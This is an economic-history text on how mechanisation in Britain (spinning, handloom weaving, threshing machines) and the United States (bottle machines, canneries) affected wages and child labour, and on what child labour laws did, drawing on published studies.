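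Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that these records provide little evidence about the incentive to mechanise, and offered new evidence for his own estimates. His figures are for a full day's work, and he assumes that most spinners worked only about 100 days a year. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answered with 1,500 more observations, which again showed low pay. They also noted that Allen had dropped the 12d figure.

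The disagreement over spinners' pay matters a great deal for explaining why the machines were invented, but much less for estimating what families lost. A hundred days at Allen's 8d a day comes to 800d a year, and 250 days at 3.7d comes to 925d. Either way, a spinner earned about 30 per cent of what a male day labourer could earn in a full year.

A household with several spinners had more to lose. A pamphlet from about 1794, reproduced in the Modern History Sourcebook as *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, put the earnings of a wife and four children at six or seven shillings a week. The pamphlet attacked the machines, but its figure is plausible. At the rates Humphries and Schneider found for the 1790s, a woman made about 2s in a six-day week and a girl about half that, so a wife and four children could have made 6s if all the children spun full time. A male labourer earned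 just under 8s if he found work every day, so without the spinning such a family would have lost over two fifths of its income.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) treats spinning as the benign case of early mechanisation, because cheap yarn set off a boom in weaving that gave displaced workers other work. This fairly describes Lancashire, where attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779, but not the country as a whole. In 1820 the cotton industry employed about 366,000 people, counting both factory workers and hand weavers, which was roughly half the number who had spun by hand in 1770. Many of the new jobs were for men or were far from the villages of Suffolk and Gloucestershire.

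### Handloom weaving

Weavers also worked at home. Young children wound yarn onto bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and adolescents might work a second loom. As the spinning mills turned out more yarn, merchants competed for people to weave it. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, finds that weavers earned about as much as building labourers around 1770, and two or three times as much at the height of the boom.

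Hand weavers' pay fell from 20s a week in 1806 to 8s 3d in 1820 and 6s 3d in 1830, according to the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52s a week in 1814 but only 12s in 1833. After rent, loom repairs and similar costs, the 12s left 7s 9d for food, clothes and everything else. Much of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

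For a long time the number of weavers did not fall with their pay.

| Year | Hand weavers in cotton | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 220,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

The timing only partly supports the link Acemoglu and Johnson make between the power loom and the collapse in hand weavers' pay. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820. At the speeds Allen gives, and with a factory's longer hours, they could do the work of perhaps 25,000 hand weavers, about a tenth of the number then at work. By then a weaver's pay had already fallen by almost 60 per cent. Overcrowding probably caused much of this early fall, since weaving was easy to learn and the trade took in another 56,000 people between 1806 and 1820. The power loom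 better explains why pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a man weaving by hand at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

Weavers had few other jobs to move to. Until the 1820s the factories were not growing fast enough to take many of them, and most factory jobs went to women and children. Some men also refused to give up control of their own hours for a supervised shift. Weavers therefore tended to stay in the trade, and a count of lost jobs would have shown no problem as late as 1831, although they had lost most of their income.

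The weavers' earlier prosperity helped to bring in the power loom, which then ruined them. Allen calculates that the first commercial power loom, patented by William Horrocks in 1803, could cover its costs at about 38 passes of the shuttle a minute because the labour it replaced was so expensive. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, it would have needed 64 passes a minute, which by his reckoning loom-makers did not achieve until 1822. In Ulster, where wages were much lower, linen weavers were still working by hand in the 1840s. Power looms spread there after the Famine had reduced the population and pushed up wages.

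### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Until the end of the eighteenth century, labourers threshed grain by hand to separate it from the stalk. This was the main winter employment in the countryside. A threshing machine driven by horses or water could do in weeks work that had taken men months, according to a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Women had also done much of their spinning in winter, when there was no field work, and by 1830 many farming families had lost both winter incomes.

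About 3,000 riots broke out between the summers of 1830 and 1832. Labourers burned farm buildings, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" and, above all, smashed threshing machines. These attacks do not prove that the machines caused the riots, because people with other grievances may attack what is nearby. Historians have also blamed bad weather, poor relief and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms.

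In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They used newspaper advertisements for farms to find where the machines were in use, and found more riots in those places. Farmers might have bought machines where relations with their workers were already bad, so Caprettini and Voth also used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict where machines would spread. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that the machines mainly threshed, and does not depend on how farmers and workers got on. Parishes with more heavy soil also had more riots, which is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, provided heavy soil did not lead to it in some other way. That is open to doubt, since wheat districts may have had less winter work of any kind.

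The effect was weaker where labourers could find other jobs and stronger where enclosure had already made them poor. Caprettini and Voth also found higher unemployment where farmers had adopted the machines, so the rioters appear to have been right that the machines were taking their work.

### Wages in the country as a whole

In 2009 Allen argued that wages lagged behind economic growth for British workers in general, not just for weavers and spinners. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. He called this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s.

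The wage figure comes from the historian Charles Feinstein, and others dispute it. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 21 per cent on Feinstein's estimate, 25 per cent on Allen's and 51 per cent on Gregory Clark's. An older study by Lindert and Williamson estimated that wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein and Clark have almost the same figures for money wages, so they disagree mainly about prices. Feinstein put bread and flour at about 30 per cent of a working family's spending. Clark at first put them at 18.5 per cent, partly based on a 1734 political pamphlet. He later raised his figure to about 30 per cent, but his estimates of individual prices, especially that of bread, still differ from the others.

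Acemoglu and Johnson weigh these choices and prefer Allen's index for good reasons, although their thesis also depends on slow wage growth. Both sides agree that real wages stagnated until 1815 and rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s. They disagree about the twenty years between, and Clark's optimistic average for those years could be right even if workers in the hand trades were ruined. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

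Another objection concerns how national income was divided. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by ITIF, an American think tank that argues for faster innovation, cites a study that found labour's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870. Labour's share could have fallen before 1820, but the finding is hard to reconcile with Allen's account, in which profits grew at the expense of wages until about 1840.

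### Why pay eventually rose

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book withdrawing that opinion. In between, he had joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief, so Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed his mind, though no document proves it.

They explain what Ricardo saw by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, so an eleventh would add about ten more. New machines then let five people make 150 pieces. Average output per worker triples, from 10 to 30, but if five people can mind all the machines, a sixth would add almost nothing. Employers decide whether to hire another worker, and at what wage, by how much that worker would add. Average productivity can therefore rise a lot while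 the demand for workers falls.

Allen attributes the later recovery to the accumulation of capital. The new machines made capital scarce and very profitable, owners reinvested much of what they earned, and in time each worker had enough equipment for wages to grow along with output. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work. Railways, engineering and the manufacture of standardised parts needed people to design, repair and maintain things and to keep records, and these jobs made an extra worker worth hiring. They add that workers needed the power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and the law had obstructed trade unions.

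Votes and unions could have helped to keep real wages growing, but they cannot have started the growth. Real wages were already rising by the late 1830s, whereas most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in the 1870s. The effects of investment and new work are harder to separate, because railways were both a huge investment and a source of new occupations. Investment was probably not enough by itself, because a factory worker's real wage rose little between about 1820 and 1850, despite decades of heavy investment by cotton mill-owners.

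Bootmakers fared much better when their trade mechanised in the second half of the century. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) used individual census records from 1851 to 1911 and found that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared while 144,000 new ones appeared. Few established bootmakers lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, argues that when a machine spreads slowly, older workers can live off the remaining demand for their skill while newcomers have to look elsewhere. A bootmaker's children could then still depend on his wage, although his sons would need a different trade.

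### Poor relief before and after 1834

Displaced workers had some protection. Under the Old Poor Law, each parish taxed local property to support its poor, and from the 1790s many parishes in the south and east of England also topped up the wages of men in work. The best-known scale, which magistrates adopted at Speenhamland in Berkshire in 1795, depended on the price of bread and the size of the family. When a gallon loaf (nearly nine pounds of bread) cost a shilling, a man was due 3s a week, plus 1s 6d each for his wife and every child. If the family earned less, the parish made up the difference.

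The scale for a labourer with a wife and four children was 10s 6d. With just under 8s from his work and 6s from spinning, the family would have been above the scale and received nothing. Without the spinning, it would have received about 2s 8d, less than half of what it had lost. Practice varied widely, and many parishes never used a scale, so this was near the generous end of what a family could expect.

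Such a rule also gave parents less reason to send their children out to work. Because the parish counted the whole family's earnings, a child who brought home a shilling could cost the family a shilling of relief. The overseers who ran the system had reason to put children to work, since a child's earnings saved the ratepayers money. Many parishes organised spinning for the poor, in workhouses or at home, and merchants competed for contracts with workhouses to get cheap yarn. Humphries and Schneider identify six children among the 39 spinners in the accounts of one parish in Ely in the 1730s.

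Landowners complained about the cost, and critics blamed wage supplements for encouraging idleness and large families. Allen thinks they mistook the cause, and that farm labourers needed relief because spinning machines had put their wives out of work. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into larger unions under a central commission. It aimed to limit relief for able-bodied adults to workhouses, where families lived apart and conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Many unions kept paying relief to people in their homes. Where the law took effect, a family lost its supplement but could keep everything a child earned. Both changes gave parents more reason to find the child a job.

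### Did lost earnings send children to work?

The 1794 pamphlet describes a visit to a spinning works where girls of about 14 ran the machines with no woman in charge of them. Asked why his wife was not there, the master replied that he was unmarried. He said many parents objected to sending their daughters, but others were so poor, and had so little work to give them, that he was never short of hands. This is one conversation in a polemic, but it describes the income channel exactly: families who had lost work to the machines sent their daughters to tend them.

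The weavers' budgets show how strong the pressure could be. Quarry Bank's starting wage for full-time work in 1851, about 2s 6d a week, would have added nearly a third to the 7s 9d that the Colne family had left to live on in 1833. The southern families who moved to the mill towns in the 1830s had to live partly on their children's factory pay. The memoirs Humphries studied show more child labour among boys born between 1791 and 1850, whose parents lived through the collapse of the hand trades.

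This evidence does not measure how many children went to work because their parents lost their trades. The memoirs point to other causes, such as absent fathers and large families. Mills were also hiring more children at the time, so some would have gone to work even if their parents' pay had not fallen. A firm answer would require comparing the children of displaced workers with similar children whose parents kept their trades, which the surviving records of spinners and weavers make very hard. The 1834 cuts in relief don't settle the question either, because limits on children's hours in the mills came into force at almost the same time.

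In villages without a mill, the loss of spinning probably reduced children's employment. Children had spun from the age of five, and farmers would not hire them so young. The pamphlet describes mothers with three, four or five children at home who had no wool to spin and no other paid work within reach. They broke up hedges for firewood and sold some of it to village tradesmen. Their children had stopped working because the spinning was gone, and the families were poorer as a result.

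## Glassworks and canneries in the United States, 1880–1920

In American bottle works, a machine took over children's jobs in the factories where they worked, whereas the English village children who spun wool had lost their work to factories many miles away. The main American campaign against child labour gave the machine more credit for reducing it in the industry than the laws the campaign had fought for. Fruit and vegetable canneries mechanised in the same period. Because they were spread over many states with different laws, economists have been able to compare the effects of the machines and the legislation.

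### The boys around the blower

Until 1904 glassworkers made nearly all bottles by hand. Flannery (2009), in *Child Labor Reforms and the National Child Labor Committee*, describes this work in Pittsburgh, then the centre of the American industry. The furnace room held many small teams, called shops, each with two or three skilled men and three or four boys. The gatherer dipped an iron pipe into the molten glass, the blower shaped the bottle, usually inside a metal mould, and the finisher formed the neck.

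The snapping-up boy carried the loaded pipe from the gatherer to the blower. The mould-holding boy crouched at the blower's feet and opened and closed the mould around each bottle. The carrying-in boy took the bottle to a reheating furnace called the glory hole, then to the finisher, and finally to an oven where it cooled slowly so it would not splinter. The cleaning-off boy filed leftover glass from the end of the pipe. All but the mould-holding boy ran about for the whole shift.

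Employers classed all this as unskilled work, although a boy had to handle many different moulds, judge when the glass was hot enough to rework, and avoid dozens of other boys carrying hot glass. If he stumbled and broke a bottle, the blower, who was paid by the piece, lost part of his wage. Few if any of the boys became blowers, according to the University of Toledo's *Batch, Blow, and Boys*, because the unions limited apprenticeships and mostly kept them for relatives of skilled workers. The boys' prospects were worse than those of child workers in cotton, many of whom at least grew up to be experienced mill hands.

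Many of the boys worked at night. The writer John Spargo visited a bottle factory whose night shift ran from 5.30 in the evening to 3.30 in the morning. About forty boys worked there, at least ten of them under 12, and the foreman told him that the barbed wire on the fence was to keep them in. A new kind of furnace had given owners more reason to run night shifts. Factories used to melt glass in pots, and filling the pots and melting the glass took up nearly half the time (Stern, 1927, *Productivity of Labor in the Glass Industry*). The continuous tank, which American factories adopted from about 1888, supplied molten glass without a break, so it was idle if the owner sent everyone home in the evening. But boys worked at night before the tank was adopted. Florence Kelley, later a leading campaigner against child labour, saw them in a glass factory near Pittsburgh in 1871, when she was 12.

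### The Owens machine and the letter of 1913

Michael Owens, a former glassworker, developed the first fully automatic bottle machine, which came into commercial use in 1904. It gathered its own glass from the furnace. The first model had six arms fitted with moulds. A later one had 15 and could make more than 75,000 quart fruit jars in 24 hours, according to the trade journal The Glassworker.

The machine had no blowpipe for anyone to carry or clean and no glory hole to run to, and it opened and closed its own moulds. A description from the time, quoted in Pacific Standard's *How the Owens Bottle Company Helped End American Child Labor*, lists the gatherer, blower, mould boy, snap boy and finisher among the things the machine did not need. The list does not include the boy who carried finished bottles to the cooling oven, and Stern writes that the machine displaced all the blowers but only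 "most of their helpers".

In 1913 a special agent of the National Child Labor Committee (NCLC), the main American group campaigning against child labour, wrote to thank Owens. Flannery says the agent credited him with virtually ending child labour in the nation's bottle factories, especially at night, which the committee admitted it had been unable to do. Invention & Technology's *Owens AR Bottle Machine* gives the more familiar version, in which the committee declared that the machine's rapid introduction had done more to eliminate child labour than its own efforts at legislation.

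The committee had spent nearly ten years working for new laws and had no obvious reason to belittle them, so its opinion deserves some weight. Its frustration with the law is easy to understand. As chief factory inspector of Illinois, Kelley had prosecuted 542 violations of the child labour law in 1895 and 520 in 1896, and had pursued the Illinois Glass Company, the state's largest employer of children. The governor who had appointed her then lost an election, and her replacement had been on the glass company's payroll for 27 years.

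The employment figures, however, only partly support the letter of thanks. Glass factories employed 7,116 children under 16 in 1899, 6,435 in 1904, 3,561 in 1909 and 1,413 in 1919. The number fell by about a tenth before the Owens machine could have had much effect, then by 45 per cent in the next five years, which fits the machine's arrival well. But these totals also cover window glass, tableware and other goods, and Flannery points out that factories outside the bottle trade mechanised more easily and cut their workforce sooner.

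Even in bottles and jars, the Owens machine competed with semiautomatic machines, whose number Stern reports grew from 20 in 1897 to 250 in 1905. The owners of the Owens machine restricted its use, and in 1917 the country had 200 Owens machines and 428 semiautomatic ones. By 1912 every state also had some legislation on child labour or compulsory schooling, and a ban on night work may have encouraged factory owners to buy a machine that needed few boys. The Owens machine clearly removed the boys' tasks wherever a factory installed it, but how much of the national decline it caused before 1913 is much less certain.

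### Why Pittsburgh kept its boys

When the NCLC thanked Owens, boys were still working day and night in the factories in and around Pittsburgh that made bottles by hand. In 1905 Pennsylvania had banned night work for children under 16 in almost every kind of business, with a single exception for these factories. Reformers tried for nearly a decade to remove the exception.

The glassworkers' union was particularly strong in Pittsburgh and delayed the new machines there, while bottle makers elsewhere automated and could produce more cheaply. To survive, the Pittsburgh owners ran their factories through the night and relied more heavily on children, somewhat preferring younger ones because they cost less. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the most common age among workers in the bottle trade was 16 nationally and 14 in Pennsylvania. The Owens machine thus reduced demand for boys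 in the factories that bought it but, for some years, raised demand in the factories competing with them.

Official statistics probably understate how many boys worked in glass factories. For a federal report published in 1886, an investigator sent questionnaires to forty glass factories, including several Pittsburgh bottle works. Seventeen replied, but none of the Pittsburgh bottle works did, although their region made more bottles and employed more boys than any other.

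Nearly all major American unions supported limits on child labour, but the glassblowers' union did not. In Zilibotti and Doepke's model, workers favour a ban because children compete with them for jobs. The glass boys didn't compete with the blowers but helped them, by holding their moulds and carrying their bottles. If the law had barred boys from night work, a blower might have lost his night shift as well. Reformers in Pennsylvania therefore lacked the union support that had been invaluable in other states, and faced what the publisher's summary of Flannery's *The Glass House Boys of Pittsburgh* calls a web of collusion between union representatives, owners and legislators.

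The exception ended in 1915, which the same summary attributes mainly to advances in bottle-making that reduced the need for child workers. Flannery's own abstract, reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Flannery on the Glass House Boys of Pittsburgh* (2010), is more cautious and describes intersecting social, political, cultural and economic forces. The two accounts are compatible. Factory owners who could make bottles with few or no boys had less reason to fight a ban, so the machine could have made it easier to pass the law that reformers had wanted since 1905. This does not mean the law was unnecessary, since surviving hand factories would still have had a reason to hire boys.

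### Husking, snipping and peeling

Canneries needed many workers for a short time. Most packed one or two local crops, and some ran for only six weeks to three months a year. Fruit and vegetables spoiled quickly, so they had to be canned soon after they arrived. Matthews (1930) describes the children's work in *Children in Fruit and Vegetable Canneries*, a survey for the US Children's Bureau. Even the youngest husked corn, snipped the ends off beans, hulled berries and peeled tomatoes, cutting out the core and slipping off the skin after scalding had loosened it. Others worked in the loft, dropping empty cans down a chute to the filling machines. Boys carried pails of tomatoes across wet floors and stacked filled cans in iron crates, which was one of the most tiring jobs in the cannery.

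The first canning machines threatened skilled craftsmen more than these children. Brown and Philips (1986), in *Craft Labor and Mechanization in Nineteenth-Century American Canning*, find that cannery owners appear to have concentrated on machines that made craftsmen easier to replace, rather than machines that saved unskilled labour. That helps explain why the share of workers under 16 in canneries changed so little at first, from 8 per cent in 1900 to 9 per cent in 1909.

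By 1919 children made up only 2 per cent of the cannery workforce. More canneries had by then installed corn huskers, can-closing machines and mechanical conveyors, which took over much of the hand work that children had done. Powered machines needed adult operators, usually men. Men's share of the workforce, which had hardly changed before, rose from 42 to 50 per cent between 1909 and 1919, while women's share stayed at about half. Adult men therefore replaced children, and the task channel worked as optimists about automation expect.

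### Comparing states and years

Machines and child labour laws reached some canneries earlier than others, which makes canning useful for testing what reduced child labour. Brown, Christiansen and Philips (1992), in *The Decline of Child Labor in the U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Canning*, compared states over time. They used figures for census years between 1899 and 1919 on child workers, capital invested in canneries, adult wages, and the child labour and schooling laws in force. If machines were responsible, the share of children should have fallen most where canneries had invested most, whereas if laws were responsible, it should have fallen where and when states tightened them.

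They concluded that economic factors mattered more than laws. The most important was new technology, which shifted demand towards adults, and rising income also contributed. Laws on child labour and compulsory schooling did restrict the employment of children in the technologically backward canneries. This makes sense, because a law against hiring twelve-year-olds could deprive an owner of some of the cheapest workers where people still peeled tomatoes by hand, but would cost little to an owner whose machines had already replaced them. They also found that states often had to develop economically before they would restrict child labour at all.

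From 1909 the census reported only total wages, so Brown and colleagues estimated adult pay by assuming that a child still earned about 60 per cent as much as an adult, the ratio in 1899 and 1904. An error in that assumption would have little effect on the estimate. If the true ratio were 40 per cent in a workforce with nine children per hundred workers, the estimate would be only about 2 per cent too low.

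The timing of the decline is a more serious problem. Most of it came between 1909 and 1919, when child labour was falling across the country. The share of American children who worked stayed near 18 per cent from 1880 to 1910, then fell to 8.5 per cent by 1920. Child labour fell more steeply in canning, but some of that fall may have had the same causes as the national one. A federal tax on businesses that used child labour was also in effect by 1920 and covered canneries. Because the tax applied in every state, a comparison of state laws would miss its effect, and some of that effect could be mistaken for the result of investment, which was growing at the same time. It is therefore reasonable, but not beyond dispute, to credit technology more than law for the decline in canning. Economists who have studied state laws across all industries also find that they explain little of the decline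 in child labour.

### Tomatoes and peas

Children's Bureau inspectors visited 560 canneries in seven states in 1923, 1925 and 1926, after the courts had struck down the federal tax. They found 3,403 children under 16 at work, 6 per cent of the workforce, and 80 per cent of the canneries employed at least one. The inspectors came in the busiest months, when canneries hired the most children, whereas the census averaged employment over the whole year, so these figures do not mean that child labour had tripled since 1919.

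The survey is especially useful because it recorded what each cannery was packing. Some crops still needed nimble hands, while others were by then processed mostly by machine.

| Canneries packing only | Workers | Share under 16 | Share under 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | 624 | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| Tomatoes | 19,007 | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Green beans | 1,770 | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Corn | 4,902 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
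| Peas | 5,601 | 2.4% | under 0.1% |
| Tomato products, such as pulp and ketchup | 2,696 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

The two tomato rows make the most telling comparison, because the crop was the same but the share of workers under 16 was about 16 times as high in canneries that packed whole tomatoes as in those that made pulp or ketchup. Nobody had yet built a satisfactory tomato peeler, so workers peeled whole tomatoes with paring knives, and nearly half of all the children in the survey did this job. Canneries that made pulp or ketchup needed more machinery and were usually larger. They gave the more careful work of sorting tomatoes and cutting out the bad parts to women and older girls. Corn had once been a leading source of work for young children, but the husking machine had replaced most of that work.

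Laws also appear to have made a difference. Delaware, Maryland and Michigan exempted children in canneries from their limits on hours and night work. Children made up between 8.9 and 9.5 per cent of cannery workers in those three states, and between 1.7 and 4.0 per cent in the other four. Crops explain part of the gap, because Wisconsin packed mostly peas and Maryland mostly tomatoes. But Indiana was the leading tomato state of the Middle West, and only 3.5 per cent of its cannery workers were under 16. Indiana's canneries were also larger on average than Maryland's, and they seldom brought in migrant families, whereas about half of those in Maryland and Delaware did. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the law, but it fits the conclusion that laws mattered most where the work was still done by hand.

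As written, the laws should have had a larger effect. Inspectors found 1,127 children under 14, of whom 882 were below the legal working age in their state. Many canneries were in small, remote places on islands or necks of land, where people recognised an inspector early enough to hurry the children out of the building.

Mechanisation also weakened the canners' case for special treatment. Legislators had accepted that crops would rot without child workers and that a cannery was a healthy place, more like a farm than a factory. Matthews observes that the comparison with farming stopped being persuasive once canneries were full of machinery. Exemptions later became less common, although several important canning states kept them.

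### Coal sorters and cash children

Machines also replaced children in a few other well-known jobs. In department stores, cash boys and girls carried customers' money between the sales counters and the cashier until owners installed pneumatic tubes. At coal mines, breaker boys sat over chutes and picked stone and slate out of the coal by hand until mechanical sorters replaced them. The Samuel Gompers Papers, a documentary history project, discuss both alongside the glass machine and judge that labour-saving machinery probably did more than the National Child Labor Committee (NCLC) to push children out of mines, mills and factories.

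Without figures for these trades, it's hard to say how quickly the change came or whether a new law prompted it. The cash children, like most of the glass boys, mainly carried things between workers, and the new equipment made this unnecessary. Canneries, however, still needed people to handle soft fruit, and at the end of the 1920s no machine could sort and hull berries.

Employers with access to cheap adult labour could also replace children without new machinery, and they often hired newly arrived immigrants who badly needed the work. In 1870 the Cutting Packing Company, a San Francisco cannery, explained that it had tried white boys, found them playful and inattentive, and hired Chinese workers instead.

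### What happened to the children and their families

No one seems to have traced the children who left the bottle works and canneries, or compared their families' incomes before and after the machines came. National figures suggest that many displaced children could have found other jobs at first. The number of working children in the United States rose by almost 20 per cent between 1900 and 1910, to nearly 2 million, while the glass industry lost about half of its child workers. Even at their peak, the glass boys were fewer than one in 200 of the country's working children, so other employers could easily have absorbed them. After 1910 the total fell, to just under 700,000 by 1930, and a child who lost a job then was more likely to stay out of work. Teenagers left work more slowly than younger children, and as late as 1920 they were more likely to be working full time than studying full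 time.

Losing a child's wages was serious for a family that depended on them. Whaples (2005), in *Child Labor in the United States*, cites a government survey from 1917–19 in which families with working children got an average of 23 per cent of their income from the children's earnings. In a cannery, a child earned about 60 per cent of adult pay. A mother with one child working beside her would therefore have lost three eighths of their joint earnings if the child had stopped work and her own pay had stayed the same. This loss would have lasted only for the few weeks of the season.

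Reformers expected higher adult wages to make up for children's lost wages. The US Industrial Commission, a federal body, called child labour both a cause and a result of low adult pay, a loop that Basu and Van later modelled. If adults had taken over the children's jobs, their wages might well have risen. This could have happened in canning, where the share of men rose. It is less likely in the bottle works, because the Owens machine displaced the blowers as well as the boys and left fewer jobs for anyone. The machine also made bottles cheaper, but this would have saved little for a family that had lost a boy's wages.

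Children who lost their jobs did not necessarily go to school either. Nearly 6,000 people were living in the cannery camps that the Children's Bureau studied in Delaware and Maryland, and almost half were under 16. Many families stayed for weeks after schools had opened in the autumn, and local officials seldom made the children attend. If a machine replaced a child or an inspector sent her out of the cannery, she might have spent the day in the camp while her mother worked. Others may have kept working at home. Canneries continued to send out beans for families to snip by hand in their kitchens even after the bean-snipping machine arrived, and a factory census would not have counted the children who helped.

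## American child labour and schooling laws, 1880–1940

Canneries and bottle works employed only a small fraction of America's working children, so we cannot tell from their history what ended child labour in the country as a whole. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling, 1999) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by over 75 per cent between 1880 and 1930. Over the same period, every state passed child labour laws and made school compulsory. Most economic historians think other changes contributed more to the decline than these laws did.

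Minimum-age laws could have had only a limited effect on child labour because they usually covered factories and mines but not farms, where many children worked. The table combines Whaples's employment rates and farming shares for each year.

| Out of every 100 children aged 10 to 15 | 1880 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys working on farms | 22.7 | 4.8 |
| Boys in other work | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Girls working on farms | 4.6 | 1.8 |
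| Girls in other work | 7.6 | 1.1 |

Nearly three fifths of the fall in child labour among boys and girls combined took place on farms. Even if minimum-age laws had caused all of the rest, they would directly explain only about two fifths of the fall. Many of the non-farm jobs, such as domestic service, were also outside factories and mines.

The census also makes the fall in child labour during the 1910s look more sudden than it was, because of how and when the Census Bureau counted. In 1910 the Bureau told its staff never to assume that a child had no job, and officials later acknowledged that this may have inflated the count (Anderson, Kornrich and Abdelhadi, 2023, *Carrots over Sticks?*). The 1910 census took place in April and the 1920 census in January, when farms had little work. Between the two, the recorded number of children in farm work fell by 54.8 per cent and the number in other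 work by 25.9 per cent.

### Thirteen-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds

By 1900, 24 states had set minimum ages for factory work, usually about 14 in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most Southern states had none. Seventeen more states followed by 1910. Moehling used these differences between states and census data for 1880, 1900 and 1910 to estimate the laws' effects. Her triple-difference method uses three comparisons to separate those effects from other changes, such as new machines or higher wages, that would distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

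Suppose one state bans factory work by children under 14 between 1900 and 1910, while another has no such law. The invented figures below are the percentages of each age group in work in 1900 and 1910.

| | 13-year-olds | 14-year-olds | Extra fall among 13-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the new law | 20, then 12 | 30, then 24 | 2 points |
| State without the law | 22, then 16 | 32, then 27 | 1 point |

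The first comparison is over time. The share of 13-year-olds working in the first state fell by 8 points. The second comparison is with 14-year-olds in the same state, who could still work legally. Their rate fell by 6 points, so something other than the law was probably reducing work at both ages. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 2. The third comparison is with the other state, where the rate for 13-year-olds fell by 1 point more than the rate for 14-year-olds, perhaps because schools were improving. Subtracting that point leaves 1 point as the effect of the law.

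The real figures were similarly disappointing for supporters of the laws. Employment of 13-year-olds did fall in states that set a minimum age of 14, but it also fell among 13-year-olds whom no such law covered. Moehling concluded that the laws contributed little to the long-run decline. The large number of children on farms does not fully explain this result, because minimum ages seem to have had little influence even on children's work in manufacturing, according to IZA World of Labor's *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?*

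The method could overstate or understate the law's effect. If factories replaced 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, the gap between the two ages would widen and the law would look more effective than it was, so this cannot explain a small estimate. A rise in adult pay, as in Basu and Van's model, could explain one, because it would take 14-year-olds out of work as well. A triple difference would subtract that fall in 14-year-olds' work instead of counting it as a benefit of the law. But a law that barely changed what 13-year-olds did is unlikely to have raised adult pay.

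Basu himself objected that the result reflects poor enforcement and does not prove such laws are futile. Anderson and colleagues describe inspectors who owed their jobs to politics, uncooperative courts, and parents and employers who lied together about children's ages. In *History of child labor in the United States*, Schuman (2017) describes the case of Camella Teoli, who testified to Congress in 1912. Her father was unsure whether she was 13 or 14, and paid a man $4 for papers that gave her age as 14. Two weeks after she started at a mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, a machine caught her hair and tore off part of her scalp.

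### What the complete censuses show

Earlier researchers had used samples of census records, but Feigenbaum and Russo, in *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, used the newly digitised records of everyone counted in 1880, 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930. They found that minimum-age laws greatly reduced child labour in towns, especially the largest cities, but not in the countryside. The laws affected boys and girls equally, and had more effect on the children of immigrants and of people who worked in manufacturing and textiles. They had little effect on Black children. Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, also examined compulsory schooling laws and again found large effects in cities, with mixed results for Black children and for white children in the countryside.

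This only partly conflicts with Moehling's results. A law could greatly reduce work among immigrants' children in Chicago and still explain little of a national decline that took place mostly on farms. But Moehling also found little effect on factory work. Differences in the amount of data, how the laws were classified, or the years studied could each explain the conflict.

A smaller sample makes an estimate less precise but does not push it towards zero. Complete records help mainly by letting researchers study narrow groups, such as the 13-year-old children of immigrants in big cities, whose results an average for all children would hide. The classification of laws seems less important, because Feigenbaum and Russo found large effects whether they considered minimum ages alone or schooling laws as well.

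The best evidence suggests that the laws' effect depended on the period. Moehling's data stop in 1910, and Manacorda notes in *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members* (2003) that even within them the effect was stronger after 1900. The 1910s probably brought more new child labour laws than any other decade, along with stricter enforcement. Manacorda studied 44,402 children aged 10 to 16 in the 1920 census and found that almost none below their state's minimum age worked. In states with a minimum age of 14, employment stayed near zero until 13, then rose about 8 percentage points faster per year of age than before. Where the minimum was 12, the rise at that age was about half as steep.

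Almost all of this change was in paid work or in non-farm family businesses. The laws had little or no systematic effect on children's work on their own family's farm, which accounted for about half of the working children in the sample. This agrees with Feigenbaum and Russo's contrast between town and country.

Some parents may have hidden their children's illegal jobs from the census, as mill families in Belper seem to have done with their younger children in 1851. Manacorda responds that older teenagers worked more in states with a high minimum age than in states with a low one, which is hard to explain by concealment. He admits that this evidence is far from conclusive.

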